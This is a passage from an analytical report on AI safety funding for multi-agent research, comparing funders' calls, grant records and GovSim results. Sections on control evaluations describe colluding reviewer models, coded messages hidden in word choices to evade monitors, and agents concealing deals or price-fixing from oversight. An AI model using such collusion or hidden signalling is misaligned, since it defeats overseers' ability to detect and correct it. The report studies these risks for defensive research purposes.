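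These measures make switching easier, but a company may still prefer a protocol that keeps customers on its own platform. ARIA presents freedom from such platforms as one of the programme's benefits. The platforms' owners have the most to lose from that freedom, and the tools may depend most on their cooperation.

### Secure agreements to do harm

A secure contract makes both sides keep an agreement, even if it harms others. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 if both keep prices high and 5 if both cut them. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without such a contract both cut their prices and buyers pay less.

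Now suppose each seller's agent deposits 6 in a smart contract, and a seller that cuts prices forfeits its deposit to the other. Like the contract for the fishing lake, this makes cooperation more profitable. If the other seller keeps prices high, a seller earns 10 by doing the same and 9 by cutting. If the other seller cuts, it earns 8 by keeping prices high and 5 by cutting too. But here the sellers' cooperation means that buyers pay higher prices. A court could refuse to enforce a price-fixing deal, but the smart contract enforces it automatically, so removing the intermediary also removes a possible safeguard for buyers.

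ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may help misaligned agents or malicious people to "collude and cartelise against humans". Yet it lists agents' ability to hide the true nature of their interactions from oversight as one of their advantages over people. Its main safeguard for the Arena is a committee that will give independent opinions on matters such as rule changes, the disclosure of security flaws and challenges that might produce dangerous abilities. The committee could stop ARIA from running a reckless competition, but it would have no control over what people do with the published tools.

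ARIA's fourth stage doesn't solve the problem either, because each agent reports to its own user, who in a cartel is one of the people profiting. Foresight's work on collusion and the AI Safety Fund's grant for decentralised oversight address the problem more directly, since both are meant to find harm that the parties to a deal have no reason to report. Foresight also favours protocols that make agents' incentives and decisions clear to outsiders, which may be hard to combine with contracts designed to keep information private.

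Cryptography might reduce that conflict. A regulator could require sellers' agents to prove that their contracts contain no penalty for cutting prices, without revealing the other terms. But the regulator would first have to know that a contract existed, and two agents that can communicate secretly could hide an illegal one.

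## Multi-agent work inside general safety programmes: Open Philanthropy and government institutes

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also asked for research on secret messages between AI models, as one of 21 topics in a general call for technical safety research. It planned to award about $40 million and reserved none of it for multi-agent work, so a project on bargaining between agents would have to compete with, for example, one on detecting lies inside a single model.

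### Why single models might come first

Open Philanthropy's reasons for choosing its topics can support an argument that multi-agent work should wait, though it did not make that argument explicitly in its calls. In 2025, it was especially interested in the possibility of an AI system accidentally developing goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. It acknowledged that this was speculative, but noted that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications. It also wanted to prepare for the possibility of AI automating most of the tasks of knowledge workers within a few years. A system with that much responsibility and the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe without interacting with another agent.

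Safe interaction also seems to require safe models. Suppose the agents of the two fishing companies have signed a contract that makes overfishing unprofitable. The penalty may not deter an agent that secretly pursues a goal of its own, because its company would pay the penalty. An AI monitor that watches a market for collusion is useful only if it reports what it finds. On this view, contracts and monitors are of little use until developers can build models that do what their principals intend.

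However, this dependence doesn't settle which kind of research to fund first. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that models will be safe, and a 90 per cent chance that safe models will interact safely. The chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Raising the first figure by ten points brings that to 54 per cent, while raising the second by ten points brings it only to 50 per cent. If the two figures were swapped, improving the chance of safe interaction would help more. A funder therefore has to judge which part is more likely to fail, and how much it would cost to improve each.

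Some protections don't depend on safe models at all. ARIA pays for security tools partly because they should work even between misaligned agents.

The argument from urgency is more convincing. People could probably recover from a price war between obedient agents and then change the rules, but they might not recover from losing control of a system. The difference is smaller if the obedient agents control weapons.

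A single competition also lets a general funder give the money to other applicants when multi-agent proposals are weak. A fund that pays only for multi-agent work may have to choose between funding weak proposals and leaving its budget unspent, as the Cooperative AI Foundation had to in 2024.

### Benchmarks for agents that work alone

Open Philanthropy was already funding research on language-model agents before the 2025 call. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced two calls on 10 November 2023. One was for benchmarks that measure how well language-model agents do important real-world tasks. The other was for a broad range of research on the effects of language models, such as opinion polls, expert forecasts and randomised trials of whether the models make workers more productive.

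The benchmark grants were to be $300,000 to $3 million each, over six months to two years. Open Philanthropy hoped they would help settle a disagreement about how dangerous AI would soon become. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 7.5 per cent among the most worried third of participants and 0.01 per cent among the least worried third. But both groups expected almost the same scores on two well-known benchmarks in 2030, so those scores were unlikely to change anyone's mind.

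A follow-up project found a more useful question, which was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that a model could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median probability was 28.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the sceptics. Because the two groups expect different results, the outcome will give at least one of them a reason to reconsider.

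Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, including some that would take a human expert several hours. In one example, an agent has to provide a meal for four people by ordering the ingredients online, hiring a human assistant through a website and telling the assistant what to cook. The agent depends on other people, but it doesn't have to deal with anyone else's agent.

Two rules made the call a poor fit for multi-agent safety. Benchmarks set in games had to meet a higher standard, because a chess score, for example, doesn't clearly correspond to any real-world effect. Benchmarks of alignment, values or ethics were ineligible, because Open Philanthropy wanted to measure how competently agents work rather than what they choose to do.

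In the Cooperative AI Foundation's terms, the call covered capabilities but not propensities. A benchmark of how much money an agent can make by negotiating with other companies' agents might have qualified, since negotiation is part of many jobs, but a test of whether the agent keeps its promises probably wouldn't have. GovSim, in which language models manage a simulated lake, would have had difficulty qualifying under either rule.

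In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened another call for proposals, on evaluating AI capabilities, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. The funder wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities, a better science of evaluation, and ways for outsiders to test companies' models. The topic closest to multi-agent safety was an agent's ability to master unfamiliar adversarial environments, such as new games, cyber threats or competition for resources.

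This ability matters because an agent that escaped human control might use it to stay free. But it is an ability to win contests, and Dafoe and colleagues had complained that machine learning already paid too much attention to those. A test that rewards only winning doesn't measure whether two agents would find a bargain that leaves both better off.

The call also covered audits in which the developer doesn't want the auditor to see its model and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test in advance. Open Philanthropy asked whether zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware could let the auditor verify the results anyway, and what this would cost for the largest models. ARIA also wants agents to use these technologies in contracts, so progress on one problem might help with the other.

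### The complaint that grants paid for better agents

In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) complained on the EA Forum that at least two of the 2023 benchmark grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. This criticism also applies to multi-agent research. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, led by Graham Neubig. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing OpenDevin, an open-source programming agent.

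Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection. Max Nadeau, quoted by defun, told applicants at a webinar that a benchmark would require "some effort" to build a capable agent, but most of the work should go into measurement. Some work on the agent is hard to avoid, because a badly designed one would make the underlying model look less capable than it is.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 calls, was more open about the downside. Before launching them, she told fellow specialists that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She asked 47 relatively senior people in AI safety whether they agreed, and published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

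The survey is reasonable evidence that the plan had support among specialists, although Cotra chose whom to ask and 17 people didn't reply. It can't show whether particular grants were wise, because she ran it before making any. Some of the support was conditional. Oliver Habryka leaned positive as long as the money paid for training runs of less than about $1 million, and would have opposed a $5 million run that trained models on many games. Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good, but worried that evaluations would create a false sense of security.

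The two grants that defun criticised were for benchmarks, and Neubig's connection with OpenDevin doesn't show that he spent the money on it. But a good benchmark gives every developer a target, no matter who created the benchmark. A benchmark for teams of agents could therefore help companies build more capable teams as well as safer ones.

The survey's more important limitation here is that Cotra told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the same money and time could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was positive about the calls but thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The survey therefore can't be used to judge whether multi-agent work should have received the money instead.

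### Where models interact in the 21 research areas

In the guide to its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar. Interaction between models is central to only two areas, both favourites. It has a minor role in five more, and one area explicitly excludes methods that rely on a second model.

| Research area | Status | Role of interaction between models |
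|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations | Favourite | Central: misaligned models may collude against their overseers |
| Encoded reasoning and communication between models | Favourite | Central: models may send one another coded messages |
| Whether models can hide dangerous behaviour | Ordinary | Minor: models may coordinate the timing of sabotage |
| Reward hacking of human oversight | Ordinary | Minor: debate between models may correct human judges' mistakes |
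| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | Minor: a monitor may collude with the model it watches |
| Externalising reasoning | Ordinary | Minor: small specialised models may form a more general system |
| Conceptual clarity about risks | High bar | Minor: simulations with emergent agency may help to test definitions of an agent |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Favourite | Excluded: a method must improve the model itself |

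The other 13 areas include backdoors, unlearning, most of the work on models' internal workings and the theory of how training shapes a model. Interaction between agents has no distinct role in any of them.

In a control evaluation, one team of researchers, the blue team, designs a system that uses AI models to do valuable work safely. A second team, the red team, then controls the models that are assumed to be misaligned and tries to cause harm before the blue team catches it.

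Suppose a company has one model write programs and another review them, while staff inspect a random 5 per cent. The red team wants to get 20 sabotaged programs through undetected. If the reviewing model is honest and catches half of them, the chance that all 20 pass is (0.5 × 0.95)²⁰, or less than one in a million. If the reviewer colludes and approves everything, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An evaluation that assumed the reviewer was honest could therefore greatly overstate the system's safety.

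Colluding models may need to communicate without attracting attention. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a model that stores part of a calculation in its choice between the words "Sure" and "Alright". Ten such choices could encode any one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) messages in text that looks normal to a human reader. In experiments cited in the guide, language models learned to send one another coded messages that evade oversight.

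One possible defence is to have another model reword each message before delivering it. This would destroy a code based on "Sure" and "Alright", but a code based on the order of the facts might survive. Open Philanthropy asked for rewording methods that reliably stop hidden information from getting through.

Both of these areas typically concern a system that one developer controls. A company couldn't reword the messages between its own agent and a competitor's without the competitor's consent. No area is specifically for research on agents that belong to different principals. Still, methods for detecting coded messages could help a regulator who suspects that sellers' agents are fixing prices.

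In its area on externalising reasoning, Open Philanthropy suggested connecting small, specialised models that would communicate in ordinary language, so that people could follow more of the system's reasoning. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar arrangement, in which specialised agents become generally capable as a group without anyone noticing. Both could be right, because a developer who deliberately builds such a system can read all of its messages, while there may be nobody who can read all the messages in a network that grew out of many companies' decisions.

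AI debate also makes grants harder to classify. Two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them, which is meant to help people supervise a model that knows more than they do. A commenter on the call's announcement pointed out that improving debate is expensive partly because it involves multi-agent reinforcement learning. A debate project would use multi-agent methods on language models, but usually to make one developer's model safer.

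### Theory, unfamiliar topics and too few grantmakers

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy favoured thorough experiments over theory for answering questions about current language models wherever possible. It still wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as those that would require a search through every possible input. Theorists had to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims.

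Game theory was a poor fit for the call. The closest area was conceptual work on risk, where Open Philanthropy set a high bar. It said that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might not be able to recognise the useful proposals. A theorem about bargaining between AI systems would have had a better chance at the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose reviewers expected such work.

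Open Philanthropy said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, and didn't claim that it contained the most important topics in AI safety. It expected to fund some projects outside the list, although projects on the list would have priority. The lack of an area for agents with different principals is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy considered the subject and rejected it.

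A staff shortage may have been part of the reason. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its work for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He also said it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

This weakens the case for a single competition, which directs money to the best work only if the judges can recognise good work in every field. An expert on the inner workings of models may underrate a good proposal on bargaining, or fail to notice when one repeats an old result. Specialist funders have the opposite bias, since they rarely have to ask whether their whole field deserves the money.

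Even people who want to put single models first may disagree with the choice of topics. The commenter who raised the difficulty of debate also regretted that so little of the call dealt with building systems that do what their developers intend. By that standard, most of the areas might help only indirectly, because they concerned evaluation or basic science.

### Risks that no category covers

The main reply to the single-model view is that some risks come from how models interact, so a programme organised around single models will overlook them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* makes this argument, and Google DeepMind claims that the complexity of interactions between agents is "outpacing existing safety models". Both organisations sponsor the joint call. Their claims are too general to show how large the neglected risks are.

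Open Philanthropy's definition of failure is better evidence of a gap. In the research area on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. It excluded simple mistakes because it expected them to disappear as models improved. The AI drivers that blocked an emergency vehicle made that kind of mistake.

A red team that looked for rule violations would miss conflict between obedient agents. For example, two agents might bargain so hard for their companies that the talks collapse, even though neither has made a mistake or broken its developer's rules.

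The same gap appears in "if-then commitments", which Open Philanthropy gave as a reason to improve evaluations. In these commitments, a developer promises to take a certain action, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if one of its systems reaches a dangerous level of ability. Suppose the threshold is being able to complete eight of the ten steps in a cyberattack. Three companies each have a model that can do only four, but together the models can do all ten. Someone who used all three could complete the attack, yet no model would have reached the threshold and no company would have to act.

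Specialist funders can leave gaps too. The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes single-agent safety from the joint call, partly because other programmes support it. But the joint call and a general safety programme could each reasonably assume that the other would fund a study of whether training a model to be helpful also makes it easier for other companies' agents to exploit. The general programme might see this as a commercial problem, since the model isn't pursuing a forbidden goal. The joint call would probably reject it as a study of one model's training unless the team also tested a population of agents.

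Open Philanthropy could have filled much of the gap without a separate fund. It could have added a 22nd research area on agents with different principals and hired someone to judge the proposals, which would still have competed with all the others. It would not have had to decide in advance how much funding the subject deserved.

### What government institutes test

Some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests have relied on benchmarks funded by philanthropists. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute and its American counterpart used two of these, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers skills in biology research, such as designing laboratory protocols, and Cybench contains multi-step computer security problems. What philanthropists chose to fund therefore affected what governments could readily measure, which in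 these cases was the ability of a single system.

The institutes also influenced the philanthropists. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, and took several of its research questions from the institute's priorities for academic collaboration. These questions asked how to:

- predict whether performance on a task will improve smoothly
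- divide dangerous capabilities into parts that evaluators can track
- grade long tasks on a continuous scale
- use further training to expose abilities that a model is hiding

None of the four is about interaction between agents, but Open Philanthropy selected them for a call on capabilities, so they don't represent everything the institute wanted to study.

Testing before release favours single models. A developer has a finished model and a planned release date, so an institute knows what to test and when. But agents from different companies start interacting gradually, and nobody submits the whole group for inspection.

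An institute could partly solve this by testing a new model alongside models already in use. For example, it could run them all in a simulated market and measure whether adding the new model makes collusion more likely. It couldn't test every combination of models, so it would have to choose a few, perhaps those that resemble the markets where companies plan to use the new model.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals on evaluations sought realistic test environments, built on Inspect, for agents. Tests that put several developers' agents together would be cheaper to repeat if the agents could share one of these environments.

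## How far the balance moved from theory to experiments

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant record is the best test of the claim that money moved from theory to experiments. The foundation has made grants in this field since 2021 and publishes the amounts. Most other funders started later or fund multi-agent work alongside many other things.

The claim that funding moved from theory to experiments is partly right. The Foundation's awards shifted towards language models in 2024, although the call they were made under didn't ask for work on them. But most of the money that favours experiments came from new programmes. The clearest move away from theory was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and most of the experiments it turned to don't involve interacting agents.

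### Seventeen grants sorted by method

Two lists from the Cooperative AI Foundation, dated December 2024 and July 2025, describe 17 grants. A grant counts as theory here if the work described in its summary is mainly developing definitions or mathematical methods. It counts as a multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) experiment if the researchers train small agents, and as a language-model experiment if they train or test language models. Grants that combine two of these are "mixed", and the rest are "other".

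Most grants are easy to classify, but a few require judgement. Doshi-Velez's project on humanitarian negotiations is mixed, because it uses MARL to plan coalitions and language models to read case files. The summary of Taylor's grant doesn't mention language models, but the Center on Long-Term Risk trains them in its experiments on spite, so the grant counts as a language-model experiment. Hatz's grant is "other" because its summary doesn't specify which systems she will measure. Gerstenberg and Sadigh's is "other" because it is about human judgements. The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave 373,000 Swedish kronor to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which is classed as "other" because it funds a scoping study meant to alert diplomats to the risks that interacting agents pose to international peace.

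The dollar figures assume $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten kronor to the dollar. The sterling rate comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gives its largest grant as £385,000 in its guidance and $500,000 in its list. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's own researchers, used $1.25 to the pound. That rate would lower the total by only about $12,500.

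| Start | Theory | MARL experiments | Language-model experiments | Mixed | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 ($500,000) | 1 ($216,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 ($716,000) |
| 2023 | 1 ($124,000) | 2 ($147,000) | 1 ($450,000) | 1 ($189,000) | 0 | 5 ($910,000) |
| 2024 | 1 ($233,000) | 1 ($151,000) | 2 ($641,000) | 2 ($354,000) | 1 ($500,000) | 7 ($1,879,000) |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 ($97,000) | 0 | 2 ($101,000) | 3 ($198,000) |
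| Total | 3 ($857,000) | 4 ($514,000) | 4 ($1,188,000) | 3 ($543,000) | 3 ($601,000) | 17 ($3,703,000) |

By this count, funding did not move steadily from theory to experiments. Purely experimental projects, with either kind of agent, made up one of the two grants in 2021, three of five in 2023, three of seven in 2024 and one of three in 2025. The subjects of the experiments changed more clearly, with language models featuring in one of the three experimental grants in 2023 and two of the three in 2024.

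The result also depends on whether one counts grants or dollars, and on where the mixed grants go.

| Coding | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model experiments only | 1 of 5 grants, 49% of money | 2 of 7 grants, 34% of money |
| The same, plus Doshi-Velez | 1 of 5 grants, 49% of money | 3 of 7 grants, 45% of money |
| Theory only | 1 of 5 grants, 14% of money | 1 of 7 grants, 12% of money |
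| The same, plus grants that mix theory and MARL | 2 of 5 grants, 34% of money | 2 of 7 grants, 20% of money |

Language-model experiments' share of the number of grants rose, but their share of the money fell, because Jaques and Levine's $450,000 grant made up half of the funding that started in 2023. Across all 17 grants, theory received $1,186,000 under the broader definition, and language-model experiments received $1,188,000 under the narrower one.

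With so few grants, even the rise from one in five to three in seven could easily be luck. Four of the 12 grants that started in 2023 and 2024 involve language models. If four of the 12 were picked at random, at least three would be from 2024 about 42 per cent of the time.

### Sorting by approval instead of starting date

A project may start long after a funder approves it, so start dates can make a change in the funder's choices harder to see. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grants from earliest to latest. Three projects that started in 2024 (Gerstgrasser and Parkes's, Procaccia's, and Gerstenberg and Sadigh's) come before Jaques and Levine's, which started in 2023, so the Foundation had probably approved all three before it opened its call in January 2024.

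That leaves four grants with a 2024 start, to Chakraborty and Wellman (jointly), Kleiman-Weiner, Doshi-Velez, and Vinitsky. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded three proposals from the open call, worth about £660,000 in total. The three grants other than Vinitsky's add up to $854,705, or about £657,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The next closest total for any three of the four is £609,000. So the open call probably funded all but Vinitsky's project. Those three all involve language models, though Doshi-Velez uses them only as a tool.

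The change is much sharper when the grants are sorted this way. Language models featured in one of the eight grants that the Foundation apparently approved between its first two awards and the open call, and in three of the next four. Their share of the money rose from 25 per cent to 85 per cent, or to 64 per cent without Doshi-Velez's grant. Theory had at least a part in four of the eight earlier projects and in none of the four later ones, although "none" may be too strict because Wellman's preferred evaluation method is partly game theory. If the 12 grants were put in random order, at least three of the four language-model grants would fall among the last four about 7 per cent of the time.

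That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the dividing line depends on inferred dates and was chosen after looking at the grants. Still, the claim is about how a funder's choices changed, and the order of approval reflects that more directly.

### What the count leaves out

The largest sum left out of this count is the $3 million that the Cooperative AI Foundation said the Center for Emerging Risk Research would give to FOCAL, Conitzer's theory laboratory. Including it would raise theory's share of the total from 23 per cent to 58 per cent. It would also make the later decline look steeper, because the full amount would be counted in 2021, when theory would account for 94 per cent of the money.

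FOCAL didn't spend all of the $3 million in 2021. If the money lasted as long as the Foundation's own grant, from 2021 to 2025, and FOCAL spent both evenly, theory received $700,000 a year from this source alone. That is more than the total funding for the language-model experiments that started in 2024. New theory grants may have become rare while spending on theory stayed high.

By July 2025, the Foundation had made four grants that it had not yet described, and these could change that year's balance. Theory would have four of the year's seven grants if all four were for theory, and language models would have five if all four were for language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a page of its grants dated 20 April 2026, so there may be later awards to add.

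The Foundation also spends some money outside these grants. It supported scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Tilli and Eddington (2025) describe the work of two of them in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. One developed a way to measure how much power language-model agents have, and the other studied how well models judge what they and other models know. Both projects are experimental, but they are too small to change the totals much.

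One-paragraph summaries also don't show how a team divides its time. Procaccia's grant counts as theory, although he planned to ask people what they thought of the policies his methods produced. Barfuss might spend most of his grant on equations or on simulations, and his summary would fit either.

### What each call would accept

Funders can change the rules in their calls for proposals before the mix of grants changes, so the calls are a second way to check whether the balance moved from theory to experiments. In the table, a "simple game" has a short list of moves and fixed payoffs, like the prisoner's dilemma.

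| Call | Is theory alone eligible? | Are simple games eligible? | Are frontier agents required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, benchmarks, 2023 | No | Only if they meet a higher standard | No, but benchmarks must be for language-model agents |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if relevant to advanced AI | No |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 | Yes, in listed areas | Yes, with reasons why results should carry over | No |
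| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | Yes, mainly where experiments can't settle the question | A poor fit | No, but theory must suit real neural networks |
| Foresight Institute, multi-agent security | Possible, but it prefers working systems | Yes, judging by past grants | No |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust, 2026 | Yes, in the research track | Possible, but game theory is now marginal | No |
| Joint call, 2026 | Only in some areas, with a route to technical use | Only with a credible method for extending the results | Yes, or a method for reaching them |

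The Cooperative AI Foundation changed its priorities between 2024 and 2025 but hardly changed its rules on method. Its guidance for both years describes relevance to future systems in the same words, so theorists and experimenters faced the same tests in both.

The new areas in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call shifted it towards measurement but did not exclude theory. For both capabilities and propensities, the foundation listed theoretical work first among the projects it would like to fund, before experiments on frontier systems. A project to define spite precisely and argue about when it is harmful, for example, fell within a top-priority area.

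The 2026 joint call made a much bigger change: unrealistic assumptions, which reviewers had previously weighed as a weakness, became grounds for exclusion. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call, lists "simple auctions with discrete action spaces" among the settings where applicants need a way to extend their results. In 2025, an economist with a new theorem about auctions between AI agents could have applied by explaining why it should matter for advanced systems. In 2026, the economist would also need a plan for extending the theorem to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory.

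The sponsors of the joint call still use existing theory, as a source of ideas that now need testing. Their agenda lists Clifton's 2020 paper and Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper among the work it builds on, and they ask for testbeds in which researchers can compare theoretical measures as well as protocols and monitors.

The 2026 rules would also have excluded much of the Foundation's earlier experimental work. Hadfield-Menell's contest and Vinitsky's Diplomacy players used small agents. Jaques and Levine planned to test language models in conversation with people, but the call is for research on populations of agents. Judging by the Foundation's descriptions, few of the 17 grants would qualify, whatever their method. The joint call therefore moved away from small-scale research, both theoretical and experimental.

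### Was theory cut or outgrown?

Theory's share of funding can fall even when the amount it receives does not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's new grants for pure theory rose from $124,000 in 2023 to $233,000 in 2024, but their share of all its new grants fell slightly because the total doubled. The joint call could reduce theory's share far more. If all $10 million went to experiments, theory would receive 6 per cent of the call and the 17 grants combined, down from 23 per cent of the grants alone.

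A move in funding from theory to experiments could mean that a funder redirected money it already had, that new money came with different conditions, or that applicants started to propose different work. The funders' records support different explanations.

For the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024, redirection is the least likely explanation. It left more than half its grant budget unspent that year, so it didn't have to turn down a good theory proposal to afford a language-model one. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, its income over 2022 to 2024 was £6.76 million and its spending, including staff and events, was £4.17 million, which also suggests that money wasn't short. Reviewers' time was scarce, and language-model proposals may have taken up some that would otherwise have gone to theorists. But the Foundation tried to save that time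 by rejecting weak proposals earlier, not by narrowing the methods it accepted.

More plausibly, researchers changed what they proposed. The 2024 call was the Foundation's broadest and gave no preference to language models, yet all three of its probable awards involve them. Language models had recently become cheap to use and much more capable, so researchers had good reasons to switch to them regardless of what funders wanted. Alternatively, many theorists may have applied, but reviewers preferred the language-model proposals. Only a breakdown of the rejected proposals by method could show which explanation is right.

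Applications for the Foundation's doctoral fellowships don't show how far the balance moved either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35 per cent more than for the previous cohort, but doesn't divide them by method in its account of the increase. Of the 14 fellows the Foundation chose, one will study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a testbed with decoy agents that probe for collusion. Both projects are experimental, but they come from successful applicants, so they have the same limitation as the grants.

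Redirection becomes more likely after January 2025, the deadline for the last general research call of its own that the Cooperative AI Foundation lists among its closed applications. The next call for research projects on that list is the joint call. If the joint call has replaced the Foundation's own, theorists have lost the general call most open to their work, even though the total funding on offer is larger.

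The size of that loss depends on how much the Foundation contributed, and the published terms of the joint call don't break down the $10 million by sponsor. If the Foundation contributed $2 million that it would otherwise have awarded on its own, with 23 per cent going to theory as before, theorists would have lost about $460,000 while the field gained $8 million from the other sponsors.

The $10 million may not all be new money for AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls it a new fund and Google DeepMind calls it a new funding call, but Schmidt Sciences says the call advances two of its existing programmes, Science of Trustworthy AI and AI Agents. Schmidt Sciences' share may come from budgets that would have paid for other safety research. If so, it would add to funding for multi-agent safety but not for AI safety as a whole. This matters little for theorists of multi-agent safety,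 since nothing suggests that those budgets had been paying for their work.

The AI Safety Fund's two multi-agent grants also supplemented theory rather than replacing it. Open Philanthropy's calls provided large sums for experiments on language models but reserved none of the money for interactions between agents, so they add little support to the claim that the balance moved toward experiments. Foresight Institute's request for multi-agent security already asked for prototypes. Its later request, *Coordination and accountability*, covers cooperation between agents, along with human control over delegated decisions and the use of incentives, which broadens the subject but doesn't show a new preference for experiments.

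Including ARIA could reverse the overall result. If it made the largest awards it planned, its research track would receive £12.6 million (about $16.4 million), mostly for theory. That is more than the joint call and the Foundation's 17 grants combined, so with ARIA counted, money would have moved towards theory in 2026.

ARIA has not yet funded a research centre, so the two theory teams in its first cohort probably have smaller projects worth at most £600,000 in total, while the seven tooling teams should receive at least £1.4 million in total. ARIA had also made game theory less central before it opened the call. Game theorists therefore lost priority within a new programme, but they did not lose any existing grants.

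The strongest evidence that resources moved from theory to experiments comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its fund's large grants for theory and simple agents ended before 2023, and its own researchers committed most of their effort in 2025 to language-model experiments. Because these researchers worked for one organization with limited capacity, the experiments took time away from theory. But they mainly studied the personas of single models, so much of their effort no longer went to multi-agent research at all.

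Funders' own figures only partly show how much AI safety funding goes to research on interactions between agents. The Frontier Model Forum chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals for the AI Safety Fund's December 2025 announcement, and two of them (18 per cent) were on multi-agent systems. Open Philanthropy and Foresight Institute give no separate totals for multi-agent work. Any percentage for the whole field would also depend heavily on whether it included ARIA's programme.

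## What the funded projects have produced

Theorists expected their results to outlast present models, and experimenters expected to learn about the systems companies deploy. The published results partly support both expectations. The theorems still hold, but current language models often don't behave as the theorems predict. Other researchers have repeated and reused the experiments. The main findings held up with some newer models, but a change in wording can reverse them.

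### A shared lake for language models

The GovSim simulation is the experimenters' best case. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave five copies of a language model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses permanently. A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

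Five agents fishing a lake of 100 tons can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If each catches 12 tons, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 tons they would try to catch in the third. Each agent can catch 120 tons in a sustainable year, but only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month, yet each still has an incentive to take slightly more than the others.

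The researchers also repeated the scenario with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, using the same arithmetic. They ran each model 15 times, five in each setting.

| Model | Successful runs out of 15 | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models in the main results | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

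Removing the monthly discussion for the four best models increased overuse of the resource by 21 or 22 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The agents had mostly used these discussions to agree on a safe limit. Models choosing a catch alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time.

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they didn't foresee the long-term effects of their catches. To test this, they added one sentence telling each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, which lengthened survival by four months on average. So a model can do better in GovSim by planning better, without caring more about the other agents. Tilli raised this difficulty about complicated scenarios, and it makes the survival rate a poor measure of how cooperative a model is.

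A newcomer could also disrupt cooperation. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, although in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

The Cooperative AI Foundation deserves only part of the credit for GovSim. The paper's acknowledgements name the Foundation as a funder, along with the German research ministry, the American and Swiss national science foundations and a Swiss charity, but don't specify a grant. Kleiman-Weiner, one of the three lead authors, has a grant from the Foundation that started in 2024, but the paper first appeared that April, and the Foundation describes GovSim as an example of the environments his project would develop. Much of the original work therefore probably came before that grant.

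### GovSim with newer models

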